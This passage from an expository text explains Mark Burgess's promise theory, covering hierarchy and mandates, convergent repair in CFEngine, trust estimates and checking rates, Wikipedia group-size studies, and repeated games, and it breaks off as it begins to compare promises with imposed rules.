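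A *swarm*, in Burgess's terms, is a group of similar agents with simple behaviour and no leader. A *team* has distinct roles with clear promises. The same insects can be a swarm in the air and more like a team inside the hive.

Dividing work often saves time. Bergstra and Burgess imagine two people trained to deal with a fire, each of whom promises either to grab the extinguisher or to call for help. If they agree who does which, both jobs start sooner. But the division also removes a safeguard, because if the person who was supposed to call freezes, the one with the extinguisher may assume that help is on its way.

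### Leaders whom others promise to follow

Burgess and Fagernes, in *Laws of Human-Computer Behaviour and Collective Organization*, explain hierarchy by the links it saves. If N agents need to compare information and each deals directly with every other, they need N(N − 1) links. If they all go through one hub, they need only 2(N − 1). For ten agents that is 90 links against 18, and for a hundred it is 9,900 against 198. An ordinary member has just two links to the hub, one in each direction, however large the group. They suggest that a hierarchy starts when some agent offers to collect and compare information for the rest, and the others find that this takes less effort than doing it themselves.

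In a group of a hundred, the hub has to handle all 198 links, and as the group grows it eventually becomes overloaded. A tree spreads the load because each agent deals with only a few others, but messages then need more steps. Burgess and Fagernes express the trade-off as αk² + (N − 1)/k, where k is the number of links per agent and α is the weight given to the burden of links relative to delay. For a group of N = 26 agents with α set at 0.1, this expression is lowest at five links per agent.

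This makes it plausible that a tree can be more efficient than either extreme, but the number five has no special significance. Burgess and Fagernes say that the choice of α is arbitrary, and doubling it would reduce the best number to about four. The formula also overstates the delay. It gives the 26-agent group a depth of five, but a balanced tree with five links per agent reaches everyone from the top in two steps (1 + 5 + 20 = 26).

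A hub that collects information has no power to command. Burgess describes leadership as calibration, meaning that a leader is a common reference point for the others. It doesn't have to be a person, and a trail, a compass direction or a rule can do the job. *Promise Theory* models authority to make decisions with four promises:

- followers → leader: +mandate
- leader → followers: −mandate
- leader → followers: +decisions | mandate
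- followers → leader: −decisions

The leader's right to decide comes from the followers' promise to follow. While they keep that promise, they can't consistently make different promises on the same subject, so the arrangement can be as strict as the parties like. But Bergstra and Burgess hold that an agent can't permanently give up its autonomy, because it can always withdraw its promise, even in a strict hierarchy.

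A mandate may also cover less than the leader supposes. Bergstra and Burgess observe that managers often wrongly think their staff have agreed to follow them in everything. Delegation can even reverse the relationship. A director who puts a manager in charge of purchasing promises to accept the manager's purchasing decisions, and so becomes the follower on that subject.

### When leaving is costly

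A worker with rent to pay may not feel that they have given their manager a mandate. Bergstra and Burgess recognise this, saying that managers need a mandate unless they can back up their commands with overwhelming force or a threat, such as withholding wages. But they also say that voluntarily accepting an imposition plays the same formal role as a mandate. If one worker follows orders out of respect for the manager and another for fear of losing their home, the notation represents both with the same promise to accept decisions.

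The treatment of conquest is starker. An agent that absorbs another can promise whatever it likes on the other's behalf without violating the theory, because outsiders no longer see the other as a separate agent. This is consistent, but a model that includes only the combined agent leaves out the people who were absorbed, who have the most reason to object.

The theory can represent such pressure if the modeller includes more of the surrounding promises. Bergstra and Burgess give the example of a provider who promises somebody food on condition that they do not speak freely. The recipient's silence on its own looks like a free choice, but the conditional promise shows that they would lose the promised food by speaking. Similarly, a model of the two workers could show the difference between them by including the employer's promise of wages in return for obedience and any offers the workers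 have from other employers. Bergstra and Burgess also say that the person who depends on the food is responsible for finding another source, which is no more convincing here than it was for the villagers with one water company.

The objection therefore counts against calling all such consent voluntary in the everyday sense, but the theory can still describe the arrangement. In the theory, calling a promise revocable means only that the follower could stop following, whatever the consequences. Beside each promise to follow a leader, a modeller can note who could withdraw it and what they would lose. With a simple program, that may not be the party that made the promise. The program loses nothing if it stops following a central scheduler, but its owner decides whether it stops and bears any loss.

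## Keeping a promise by repeated repair

A courier can keep a promise with a single delivery, but many promises must be kept over time. Suppose a server promises that only the payroll manager can read a file of salaries. The file's permissions may be correct at first, but a software update may later reset them, or an administrator may open the file to everybody while looking for a fault and forget to restrict it again. A program on the server can compare the actual permissions with the promised ones every few minutes and correct any difference. Burgess calls this repeated correction *convergence*.

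### Two conditions for a good repair

Write q for any state the file might be in, q* for the promised state and R for the repair. Burgess gives two conditions:

- R(q) = q*. The repair takes any state to the promised state, which makes the promised state an *attractor*.
- R(q*) = q*. The repair leaves the promised state alone, which makes it a *fixed point*.

Strictly, the first condition includes the second, since the promised state is one of the states the file might be in. The second is still worth stating because people usually design a repair for a broken system and forget to consider what it will do to a working one. A repair that switches the file between "closed" and "open" would work once and then reopen the file at the next check. Similarly, a program that adds a line to a settings file every five minutes, without checking whether it is already there, will have added 288 copies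 after a day. The rule "add the line if it isn't there" meets both conditions.

Programmers often call such operations idempotent, meaning that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once. This is a weaker requirement than reaching the promised state, since a repair that does nothing is idempotent but never closes an open file.

A convergent repair doesn't depend on how the system got into its present state. Burgess (2011), in *Testable System Administration*, compares it to satellite navigation, where the driver enters a destination and the device works out a new route if a road is closed. In his example, a web server needs one module switched on and another, which has a security hole, switched off. The program checks only those two entries in a long settings file, and needs no information about what the rest of the file does or who manages it.

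Some repairs take several steps, and some promises allow more than one acceptable state. *Dynamic Consistency Analysis for Convergent Operators* (Couch and Chiarini, 2008) covers both cases. In one example, a repair adds worker processes to a web server one at a time until the server responds quickly enough. Couch and Chiarini count this repair as convergent if it reaches an acceptable state within a limited number of steps and then stops making changes.

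### How long a breach lasts

Suppose the program checks the salary file every five minutes and repairs it almost instantly. If the permissions change at a random moment, the wait until the next check is equally likely to be anything from zero to five minutes. A breach therefore lasts 2.5 minutes on average and 5 minutes at most. With one such change a day, the file would be open for an average of 2.5 minutes out of 1,440, or about 0.17 per cent of the time.

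The average holds only if the changes are random. A faulty script that opened the file one minute after every check would keep it open for four minutes in every five, even though every repair succeeded. Repair also can't undo what happened during the breach, such as somebody copying the salaries.

A command sent once gives no such limit. If an administrator tells a hundred servers at nine o'clock to close the file, any server that is switched off will miss the command. If the file is reopened on one of the others at ten, it will stay open until somebody notices, which could take months. According to AIwire's *LinkedIn Copes with Server Explosion with Revved Up CFEngine* (2013), LinkedIn's administrators used to broadcast commands to 80 or 100 servers at a time and could never be sure that the changes had gone through.

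The administrator could resend the command every five minutes, which would limit breaches just as well while the network was working. But a program on the server can continue the repairs when the network is down.

### Promises that undo each other

Suppose a second program on the same server promises that the finance team can read the salary file. At 9.00 the first program closes the file to everyone but the payroll manager. At 9.02 the second restores the finance team's access, at 9.05 the first removes it again, and the cycle continues for ever. Each repair is convergent on its own, and each program could correctly report that it had just fixed the file.

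Couch and Chiarini call a set of repairs consistent only if at least one state is a fixed point for all of them. The two programs have no such state. Rewriting the first promise as "nobody outside payroll and finance can read the file" would create one, and both programs would then leave the file unchanged once exactly those people could read it. But somebody still has to decide whether the finance team should see the salaries, because repeating the repairs can't settle that question.

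Conflicts are harder to find when different people write the repairs. Couch and Chiarini's paper began with a question Bergstra asked at a conference in 2007, about how anybody could be sure that their repairs were consistent. They replied that nobody can list all the repairs in force in a large, changing network, so an agent should watch whether its own part of the system settles down.

For a known list of one-step repairs, it is possible to calculate how long to wait before concluding that the repairs conflict. Suppose the list has n repairs, and the longest chain in which each depends on the one before has k. If nothing outside interferes, a consistent set must settle by the time the program has run through the whole list k times, making nk applications. In one example, the first repair connects a disk, the second starts a web service on it and the third removes any web service it finds.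 Here n is 3 and k is 2, so if the system is still changing after six applications, the repairs conflict. When separate agents act at irregular times, a failure to settle is only statistical evidence of a conflict. The agent that connects the disk may also never detect a problem, because its own repair stays done.

Repetition can also make up for repairs attempted in the wrong order. If the program tries to start the web service before the disk is connected, nothing happens, and the next pass succeeds. This works only if a repair attempted too early does no harm. Traugott, a systems administrator who worked on a rival tool called ISconf, preferred to make the same changes in the same order on every machine. He thought this was the cheapest method, and expected the alternatives to need more testing or carry more risk. Burgess conceded in 2011 that convergence could be applied only partially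 to real systems. Software usually comes in packages that change many things at once, so installing an update can wipe out settings that an administrator had carefully adjusted.

### How CFEngine does it

Burgess built this method into CFEngine, his program for maintaining computers. He told Farrow that its statements are essentially promises to fix a system in a particular way if anything goes wrong. The process has four steps:

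1. Administrators write a policy, which is a list of promised states, and publish it on a policy server.
2. Each machine contacts the server, downloads the policy and, as CFEngine's *About policy and promises* explains, extracts only the parts relevant to it.
3. A program on the machine compares the actual state with the promised one, by default every five minutes, and makes any repairs it can.
4. The program records each promise as kept, repaired or not kept.

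According to CFEngine's documentation, each machine keeps using the last policy that worked if the policy server is down. CFEngine's manual also describes a setting that gives each machine its own short delay, because thousands of machines could overload the server by contacting it at the same moment.

According to CFEngine's documentation, an authorised outsider can ask a machine to run the policy it already has, but can't push a new policy or any other new information to it. The machine controls what it fetches and when, which is how CFEngine builds the Downstream Principle into software.

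In practice the machines may have little independence. *A Tiny Overview of Cfengine* (Burgess, 2005) lists a centralised policy and self-maintenance by each machine among the program's principles. If a machine's owner has set it to fetch whatever the server publishes, it will converge to the promised state even when the policy is bad. Mike Svoboda, an engineer who worked on LinkedIn's automation, warned that someone who writes a policy for 30,000 machines without knowing enough about them can cause outages.

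### What the record of use proves

LinkedIn had about 300 servers when Svoboda arrived, and AIwire reports that three years later it was managing more than 30,000 with CFEngine. The company CFEngine (2014), in a case study of its customer, put the number at 40,000 and growing by over 5 per cent a month. Svoboda said he came across machines that had been in production for four to six months and had been logged into only twice, both times by him when he built them.

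Estimates of total use are less reliable. AIwire put the total at more than ten million, roughly a quarter of all installed servers, but did not explain where the number came from. CFEngine is free to download, so any total probably involves guesswork.

LinkedIn also found that local repair doesn't give staff a view of the whole fleet, even when every machine keeps its own promises. Its staff wanted to make 10 to 15 changes a day across the fleet but at first managed one or two. The machines could carry out the changes automatically, but people still had to work out which machines needed them. LinkedIn solved this by adding a database of what was on each machine. Svoboda and Zamboni (2013), in *Leveraging In-Memory Key Value Stores for Large-Scale Operations*, describe how each machine adds to this information every time CFEngine runs, so that staff can look up where a program is running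 or which machines have failed.

Facebook began with CFEngine and later moved to Chef, another configuration tool. AIwire's *Facebook Whips Systems Into Shape With Customized Chef* (2014) reports that about 85 per cent of the company's machines had switched by then. TechTarget's *Facebook completes Chef DevOps migration, shares lessons* reports that the move took three years and ended with the company turning off its CFEngine servers. Facebook said it had outgrown its existing system, but Phil Dibowitz, who led the move, told AIwire that the aim was not necessarily to manage more machines. He wanted a full programming language and a way for engineers to change the settings they understood without learning all the others.

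The switch counts against CFEngine as a product, but it is little evidence against repeated repair. Under Chef, Facebook's machines still contacted a server every 15 minutes and did most of the work themselves. The switch does make it harder to credit promise theory with the success of this pattern. Burgess wrote in 2011 that only CFEngine was intentionally based on the theory, yet hundreds of thousands of machines were soon following much the same routine under Chef.

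Burgess, Disney and Stadler say in *Network Patterns in Cfengine and Scalable Data Aggregation* (2007) that the theory arose as a way to describe CFEngine, so it may have improved later versions but can't have caused the early success. Burgess also suggested that the method works so well on systems that don't fully suit it because CFEngine's language encourages administrators to keep to sound practices.

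In 2026 he wrote that CFEngine's deployment proved that autonomous agents were possible and could run on a massive scale. LinkedIn's servers are evidence for that. Showing that local repair works *better* would require comparing, for example, similar groups of servers, some repairing themselves and others receiving repeated commands from a central machine. Researchers could measure how long each group spent out of its promised state and how many outages and hours of work each caused. Testing promise theory itself would require comparing teams that designed their systems with it to equally skilled teams that didn't. None of these accounts of CFEngine includes either comparison.

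### Voluntary remote calls

A machine can repair its own files, but sometimes it needs another machine to do something, such as store a backup. Ordinarily it sends a request and waits for the reply, which programmers call a remote procedure call. The server has to deal with requests whenever they come, so a crowd of clients, or one malicious client, can overwhelm it. Burgess and Begnum (2005), in *Voluntary Cooperation in Pervasive Computing Services*, designed a version in which neither side can force data or work on the other:

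1. The client posts a job on a notice board.
2. The server looks at the board when it suits the server, and takes the job if it is willing.
3. The server does the work and posts the result.
4. The client looks for the result and collects it.

Burgess and Begnum first modelled this in Maude, a language for simulating systems of communicating parts. They gave one client two jobs and had Maude search for a sequence of events that completed both. It found one, which shows that the design can work, though not that it always will. Writing the model also exposed hidden assumptions, for instance that no message could get lost and that a client had no way to end its relationship with a server. The shared notice board was also a problem because it carried more traffic than either machine and had to store whatever arrived.

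They then built a test version into CFEngine that didn't use the shared board, and tried it on backups, monitoring and sharing work between machines. They report that it worked, but give no measurements of its speed, load or resistance to attack. The two machines couldn't negotiate, so people had to decide in advance which would serve the other, and on what terms.

The delay is calculated. In the Maude version, a call takes at least eight messages, so the shortest possible time is 8t + S, where t is the time per message and S is the time the server needs for the job. If a message takes 50 milliseconds and the job takes two seconds, the total is 2.4 seconds. But this leaves out the time a job or result spends waiting for a machine to check for it. Suppose both machines check every five minutes. The client posts a job at 12.00, the server finds it at 12.03 and finishes within seconds, and the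 client collects the result at 12.05. If the job takes three minutes instead, the client won't have the result until 12.10.

Burgess and Begnum accept delays of minutes for administrative work and don't suggest their method as a replacement for ordinary calls. Such delays are fine for a nightly backup but too long for a customer loading a web page. Delays also build up when machines pass information along a chain. Burgess and colleagues point out that each link can add a whole interval, because information that misses one round has to wait for the next. With five-minute intervals, three links could delay information by as much as 15 minutes.

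### Goals that don't fit

Burgess now recommends convergence as a safeguard for AI agents too, so it matters which goals convergence suits. Burgess and Fagernes say that pursuing a goal requires knowing the target state, being able to observe the present state, and judging which outcomes are acceptable. The goal of keeping a file's permissions correct easily meets all three requirements.

A program can't keep the promise "Write a good report" by repeated repair, because there is no agreed test for whether a report is good. The program could check that the report has ten pages and no spelling mistakes, but then it would maintain only those features, and a dull report could pass every check. "Treat customers fairly" has the same problem. A promise about average response time is easier to check, provided that somebody specifies the averaging period.

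Other goals have a clear end state that the agent can't observe. A server can check who has permission to read the salaries, but not whether someone who read them last week has told a colleague. Even if it could find out, no repair would make the colleague forget, so the first condition for convergence would not be met.

An instruction to do something once needs rewording before a program can safely repeat it. A program that followed the instruction "Pay the supplier £100" every five minutes would spend £28,800 a day. "The supplier has received £100 for this invoice" describes a state, which a program can maintain if it can check a reliable record of payments. If the record is slow to update, the program may still pay twice.

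## Judging promises and deciding how often to check

A customer promises to pay a supplier £100 by Friday. On Friday afternoon the customer makes a bank transfer, and its account shows that the money has gone. The supplier checks its own account that evening and doesn't find the payment, because the transfer won't arrive until Monday. The customer concludes that the promise was kept and the supplier concludes that it wasn't, but both may be honest, as with the cat's owner and the onlooker across the landing.

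Both conclusions are assessments. In the notation of *Promise Theory*, an assessment is α<sub>A</sub>(π; t<sub>i</sub>, t<sub>f</sub>; I), where A is the agent that judges, π is the promise, t<sub>i</sub> and t<sub>f</sub> are the start and end of the period it considers, and I is its evidence, which can include measurements, hearsay and even invention. An agent can also conclude that it doesn't know. If the supplier knew that transfers can take a few days, that would have been its best answer on Friday evening.

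Sharing evidence would settle only some disagreements. The customer and supplier could compare accounts and still disagree if one took "pay by Friday" to mean sending the money and the other took it to mean the money arriving. In an example from Bergstra and Burgess, Alice and Bob share a pizza that the menu promises will be spicy, but only Alice finds it spicy.

The payment is easier to judge than the pizza. The customer can promise instead that £100 will be in the supplier's account by five o'clock on Friday, and both can promise to accept what the supplier's bank statement shows. The statement settles the matter only because both have made that promise. Bergstra and Burgess describe a similar arrangement for two clocks, where a third agent receives both times and compares them by its own standard.

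An observer may also miss the relevant event. Burgess bases this on the sampling theorem from information theory, which he takes to mean that a receiver must look twice as often as the sender may act. Agents of similar speed can't all look twice as often as the others act, so they will sometimes miss things. For example, if a payment service fails for ten minutes at a time and a shop tests it once an hour, the shop has a one in six chance of catching each failure. It could honestly rate the service as almost perfect even though several of its customers had been unable to pay.

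### Turning a record into an estimate

According to *Promise Theory*, trust usually starts at some default level and then rises or falls with the history of kept promises. A promise from an agent that nobody trusts at all is worthless, because it doesn't help anyone plan.

The rule of succession, a standard statistical method that did not come from promise theory, puts a number on this. If an agent has kept k promises out of n, the estimated probability that it will keep the next one is (k + 1)/(n + 2). A supplier that has delivered on time 18 times out of 20 gets 19/22, or about 0.86. The rule assumes that the supplier keeps each promise with the same unknown probability, and that before any deliveries every value of that probability was equally likely. This makes the estimate cautious when the record is short:

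| Kept | Broken | Share kept | Estimate for the next promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 18 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 180 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Burgess says that simple technical agents often have to start with the same 50–50 guess and revise it later.

The estimate is only as good as the assessments that go into it. If the supplier judges punctuality by when the van leaves and the buyer judges it by when the van arrives, the supplier may count 18 on-time deliveries and the buyer only 15. The buyer's estimate is then 16/22, or about 0.73. Trustworthiness is therefore always one agent's estimate of another, and two buyers can reasonably hold different estimates of the same supplier.

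In *Quantitative Promise Theory*, Burgess relates promises to Bayesian estimation, the general method of revising a probability as evidence comes in. The rule of succession is a simple case of this method, but Burgess applies the method to a different question. The rule estimates how reliably an agent keeps a promise that it is known to have made. Burgess's formula estimates whether an agent has made a promise at all, given something it did:

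P(π | e) = P(e | π) P(π) / P(e)

Here π is the promise and e is the event. Suppose half the couriers in a town have promised next-day delivery. Those couriers deliver 90 per cent of their parcels the next day and the others deliver 30 per cent, so if every courier carries the same number, 60 per cent of all parcels arrive the next day. When a parcel from an unknown courier arrives the next day, the probability that the courier had made the promise rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.5/0.6 = 0.75.

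If the customer already knows that the courier made the promise, P(π) is 1 and the formula adds no information. When the agents are unfamiliar, somebody has to guess how many of them have made the promise and how often the event happens anyway. Burgess calls this guesswork "the usual Bayesian handwaving".

He also uses these probabilities to define honesty. An honest agent is at least as likely to do something when it has promised to as when it hasn't, and a dishonest agent is at most as likely. A courier who delivers the next day 10 per cent of the time without a promise and 20 per cent of the time with one is honest by this definition, but unreliable. A courier who always delivers the next day, whether or not they promised to, counts as both honest and dishonest, so the definitions need tightening.

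### How often to check

Burgess treats trust as a way of saving work. For example, a buyer who fully trusts a supplier can put the boxes straight on the shelf without opening and counting them. A receiver first uses its estimate of an agent's trustworthiness to decide whether to deal with it, and then decides how closely to watch it. Agents that obviously keep their promises need little watching and agents that obviously break them aren't worth dealing with, so checking matters most for those in between.

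His formula for the rate of checking is:

v = √(2(V<sub>R</sub> − V<sub>S</sub> − risk)/ρ)

- v is how often the receiver, R, checks on the source, S.
- V<sub>S</sub> is R's assessment of how well S will deliver.
- V<sub>R</sub> is R's assessment of its own effort in accepting the promise, which serves as the standard for judging S.
- risk is the part of the shortfall that R decides to live with instead of checking.
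- ρ represents how involved the relationship is, and plays the part of mass in physics. With a larger ρ, the same shortfall leads to fewer checks.

With ρ = 2, V<sub>R</sub> = 10 and V<sub>S</sub> = 6, the shortfall is 4. If R accepts no risk, the checking rate is √(2 × 4/2) = 2. If it accepts a risk of 3, the rate falls to √(2 × 1/2) = 1. If it accepts the whole shortfall, it stops checking. When V<sub>S</sub> is higher than V<sub>R</sub>, the number under the root is negative, and Burgess takes this to mean that no checks are needed.

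The units are arbitrary. A rate of 2 might mean twice an hour or twice a year, and an estimate such as 0.86 doesn't correspond to any particular V<sub>S</sub> until somebody sets a scale. A manager therefore can't use the formula to set an inspection timetable without first finding out how much checking a given shortfall requires.

The square root comes from an analogy with energy that Burgess worked out with Robin Dunbar, a psychologist at Oxford. *A Quantitative Model Of Trust as a Predictor of Social Group Sizes* (Burgess and Dunbar, 2024) starts from ordinary mechanics, where the work a force does on a body equals the change in its energy of motion, ½mv². The paper keeps the equations but renames the quantities, so that stored energy becomes trustworthiness and speed becomes the rate of attention. This is a dimensional argument, based on which kinds of quantity can be equal. If trust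 has the dimensions of energy, the rate of checking should vary as a square root, but the argument can't show that trust has those dimensions.

Burgess is inconsistent about which quantity determines how often to check. In April 2026 he used the shortfall, as above. In June he made ½mv² proportional to trustworthiness itself, which, taken literally, would mean that buyers check their most trustworthy suppliers most often. Only the April version fits his explanation in words.

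An ordinary cost calculation that doesn't depend on the analogy also produces a square root. Suppose breaches occur at random, on average b times a day, and each costs d pounds a day until it is fixed at the next check. Each check costs c pounds. With v evenly spaced checks a day, a breach lasts 1/(2v) days on average, so the average daily cost is cv + bd/(2v). This is lowest when v = √(bd/(2c)). If a breach occurs every ten days on average and costs £80 a day, and each check costs £1, the best rate is two checks a day.

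This makes a square root plausible for problems of this kind, and anyone with decent records can measure b, c and d. It also has a separate term for the damage a breach does, which Burgess's formula lacks. A newsagent and a pharmacy may be equally reliable, but a patient waiting for insulin should check sooner than someone waiting for a newspaper. With Burgess's formula, the patient would have to account for this difference by accepting less risk.

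The resources a check uses also depend on who or what makes it. Burgess points out that machines can check on each other, and on people, at a practically unlimited rate, so the theory sets no limit on the effort an automated system might put into surveillance. A battery-powered vehicle would have to limit its checks more than a program in a data centre would.

### Evidence from Wikipedia

Dunbar is known for the idea that the human brain limits how many relationships a person can maintain. He describes these as layers of about 5, 15, 50 and 150 people. Burgess and Dunbar (2024), in *Causal evidence for social group sizes from Wikipedia editing data*, looked for similar limits among strangers who edit the same page. They analysed the histories of 827 Wikipedia pages, involving just over 260,000 users, in three steps:

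1. They divided each page's history into bursts of editing. A new burst began when the gap between edits was about ten times the recent average and at least a day long.
2. They counted the different usernames in each burst.
3. They scored conflict by adding a point whenever somebody undid the previous edit and a point for combative words in a comment.

The most common group size was about four, and conflict peaked in groups of about eight. Pages on cabbages and mathematics were as contentious as those on politics and celebrities, if they had existed for long enough. Automated programs made more than 20 per cent of the edits, and leaving them out reduced the typical group size slightly.

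Burgess and Dunbar attribute the pattern to mistrust. When somebody changes a page, others who care about the subject come to check the changes because they don't trust the first editor. As more people arrive, the arguments take more effort, and eventually people leave.

Their later paper, in the *European Economic Review* in 2025, develops this into a formula. The probability of finding a group of size N is proportional to √ν e<sup>−ν</sup>, where ν = 2β(N − 1)/N<sub>c</sub>. N<sub>c</sub> is the group size at which conflict peaks, and β is an efficiency, set at 1 for the Wikipedia data. The square root represents the growth of attention, as in the checking formula, and the exponential represents people leaving.

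The curve closely follows the observed group sizes, and Burgess and Dunbar report that even small changes to its form spoil the fit. But they give inconsistent values for its peak. Their equation puts it at 1 + N<sub>c</sub>/(4β), which is three when N<sub>c</sub> = 8 and β = 1. Their table also gives three, but the text gives four. They do expect the fit to be worst for small groups, because a group can't contain a fraction of a person.

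The studies are good evidence that people edit Wikipedia in small groups whose sizes follow a regular pattern, but they don't test the checking formula. Burgess and Dunbar say that they could not measure any of the rates of work in their model, so they converted them into group sizes. The editing histories also can't show how often people check, because someone who reads a change and finds nothing wrong leaves no edit. Trust is supposed to save exactly that kind of work. Nobody asked the editors whether they mistrusted each other, and some may have come to add a date or remove an obscene joke.

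The word "causal" in the title of the Wikipedia study is also too strong, because Burgess and Dunbar observed the groups without changing anything. They warn that a statistical law for groups may be only a weak guide to individual behaviour.

The link to larger groups is even weaker. With β = 0.875, the formula connects groups of 5, 14, 45.5 and 156, which are close to Dunbar's series. But Burgess and Dunbar chose this β because it reproduces the series, and they accept that the Wikipedia data support only group sizes of about four and eight.

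Burgess and Dunbar nevertheless conclude that work groups are "strictly limited in size to around four individuals" and that larger ones fail to coordinate effectively. Their curve shows how often groups of each size occurred, not how well they worked. Five editors might produce a better article than four, even if they argue more. Researchers also disagree more widely about the underlying idea. In *What human trust networks reveal about cognitive mechanisms of group cohesion*, a response to another paper on group cohesion, Acedo-Carmona and Gomila (2025) question both that paper's emphasis on group size and the role it gives to cognitive abilities.

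### When a record misleads

Any method that bases trust on past promises has trouble with agents that can change their identity. Under the rule of succession, a seller that has broken all ten of its promises has an estimated 1/12 chance (about 0.08) of keeping the next one. If it opens a new account, the estimate returns to 0.5. In *Promise Theory*, an observer can tell two agents apart only if each promises a name and the observer accepts it, so nothing in the theory prevents an agent from dropping one name and promising another.

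Buyers can make this less attractive by starting newcomers lower. If they use (k + 1)/(n + 10), a new name starts at 0.1, so a seller gains little by abandoning one with a bad record. But an honest newcomer must keep eight promises in a row to reach 0.5. Charging for new names or asking for a deposit burdens newcomers with an expense instead of a wait, which is hard on honest sellers who have little money.

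Some agents build up a good record to exploit it. A seller might deliver fifty £10 orders, raising its estimated chance of keeping the next promise to 51/52, or about 0.98, then take £5,000 for a large order and disappear. Checking less as trust grows makes this worse, because the buyer checks least when the seller has most to gain from cheating.

More small deliveries wouldn't help the buyer detect this fraud. If one new seller in twenty is planning it, and these sellers handle small orders exactly as honest sellers do, then both kinds are equally likely to complete the fifty deliveries. By Bayes' rule, the probability of fraud is still one in twenty. The deliveries are good evidence that the seller is able to deliver, but they don't help predict whether it will deliver a £5,000 order. The buyer can still protect itself by counting only orders of a similar size, or by paying for the large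 order in stages.

A software update can make a record misleading without anyone intending it. Suppose that a program has kept 980 promises out of 1,000, for an estimate of 0.98, and that a new version then fails ten times in a row. The estimate is still 0.97, because the old version's successes swamp the new version's failures. Burgess warns that estimates lag behind changes of this kind, and suggests an average that gradually forgets:

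new average = λ × old average + (1 − λ) × latest result

The latest result is 1 for a kept promise and 0 for a broken one. With λ = 0.9, the same ten failures lower the average from 0.98 to 0.34. The program also needs to store only one number instead of the whole history.

But forgetting also helps agents that want their broken promises forgotten. With λ = 0.9, a breach lowers the average by 0.1 at first, but by only about 0.01 after the agent has kept twenty more promises. If the program announces its version number, its users can instead start a new record at each update and check more often until that record has grown. New records are useful for language-model agents because how often researchers found one model breaking its promises may not hold for its replacement.

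An agent with no record of its own may ask other agents. Burgess allows reputation to count towards trustworthiness, though he calls it hearsay. Bergstra and Burgess caution against automatically trusting other agents' assessments, because those agents may use different standards.

Repetition can also make one event look like several. Suppose five people tell a buyer that the supplier with 18 successes out of 20 broke a promise. If the buyer counts five new breaches, its estimate falls from 0.86 to 0.70. If all five heard the story from the same customer, there was only one breach and the estimate should be 0.83. If that customer had looked in the wrong account, there was no breach and the estimate should stay at 0.86. The buyer would do better to ask people what happened, when, and who saw it than to collect their judgments. Asking for these details also offers some protection against a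 seller that opens twenty accounts to praise itself.

Burgess and Dunbar recognise part of the problem. Trust forms over very large numbers of events, and they say it may be useless as a practical security tool unless cues carry over from one case to another.

### Repeated games

An agent's record helps predict what it will do, but doesn't explain why it would keep its next promise. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers one explanation. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or cheat. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a player scores more by cheating, whatever the other does.

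Repetition can change this. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability p, and one player cooperates until the other cheats, then never cooperates again. Someone who always cooperates with this player can expect 3/(1 − p) points in total. Someone who cheats from the start gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, an expected total of 5 + p/(1 − p). With p = 0.9, cooperating gives an expected 30 points and cheating 14. With p = 0.2, cooperating gives 3.75 and cheating 5.25. The two totals are equal at p = 0.5.

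This is why a false identity or a single large order is dangerous. A seller that can return under a new name escapes the punishment that makes cooperation worthwhile. A seller that earns £2 on each small order and fills five a week makes £520 a year, so taking £5,000 for one large order and disappearing is worth more than nine years of honest trade. A buyer therefore can't rely on a record of small orders, however long, when placing a large one.

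Punishment also depends on assessment. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments between strategies for the repeated game. As Burgess and Dunbar recall, the winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. But suppose two players both use it, and one wrongly concludes that the other has cheated, like the supplier who looked at its account too early. The mistaken player cheats in return, the other copies that in the next round, and they go on taking turns to cheat. Each now averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3, although neither set out to cheat. They would have lost much less if the mistaken player had asked to see the bank record before retaliating.

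Players who can choose their partners can leave, which is gentler than retaliating. *How Large Social Circles Foster Trust*, from Neuroscience News, describes an experiment in which 83 people played the prisoner's dilemma in groups of two to six and could leave a group or remove uncooperative members. They cooperated in 57 per cent of their decisions, and more often in larger groups. The researchers thought group size affected cooperation indirectly, through how people remembered and used past encounters. The result is a reason not to treat four as a general limit on cooperation, although six people in a laboratory game aren't comparable with Wikipedia editors.

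*Trust and arena size* (Elsner and Schwardt, 2014) argues on theoretical grounds that choice of partners allows cooperation to become established in a group smaller than the whole population. Habits of trust may then spread where such groups overlap.

None of this helps a buyer who will never deal with the seller again, because they have no future trade to lose. They can leave the money with a third party they both accept, which pays the seller once the goods arrive. But the third party then has to judge whether the goods have arrived, and it may be able to see even less than the buyer and seller can.

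## Choosing between promises and imposed rules

Imposed rules, such as laws, are the main alternative to promises for coordinating agents, and they have some advantages. The law applies to a seller whether or not the seller cares about its reputation. A buyer who will never deal with the seller again can't penalize it by withholding future trade, but may still be able to sue.

### What rules do well

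In rule-based coordination, a designer or authority states what agents must, may and must not do. The designer or authority either assumes that agents comply, as programmers often do with their own code, or enforces compliance through inspections and penalties. Suppose a regulator requires every medical laboratory to keep its test records for five years. This single rule covers all the laboratories in the country, including any that open next year, and defines a breach the same way for each of them. A laboratory that deletes its records after two years can't defend itself by saying it never promised to keep them longer.

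Uniform behaviour takes much more work to arrange with promises than with imposed rules. In his 2005 paper, Burgess uses four promises to make two agents behave alike towards a third. Each of the two promises the behaviour to the third agent and promises the other to cooperate on it. Since every pair in a cooperating group has to exchange promises, a hundred laboratories would need 9,900 among themselves, plus 100 to the outsider, to match the regulator's one rule. They could manage with far fewer if each promised to follow a published standard, as CFEngine's machines do with a policy server, but the standard would look much like a set of rules.

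Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, makes such rules precise. If □p means "p is obligatory", then □¬p means "p is forbidden" and ¬□¬p means "p is allowed". A program can check rules written this way for contradictions, such as an act that is both obligatory and forbidden.

Promise theory had several rivals of this sort. Bergstra and colleagues list Prakken and Sergot's deontic logic with time, Glasgow and colleagues' modal logic, Lupu and Sloman's theory of roles, and Bandara and colleagues' use of event calculus, which tracks how events change what is true. Engineers also had practical systems, including Ponder, a language for writing permissions and duties for computers, and IPSec, a set of standards for protecting network traffic. Burgess says he was also reacting against control theory, the engineering of systems that a controller steers by feedback.

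### The case against obligation logics

Burgess accepted that Ponder and IPSec implement policies well enough. He objected that they take no explicit account of who decides for each machine, which makes the policies hard to analyse. His case, with later additions by Bergstra, has three steps:

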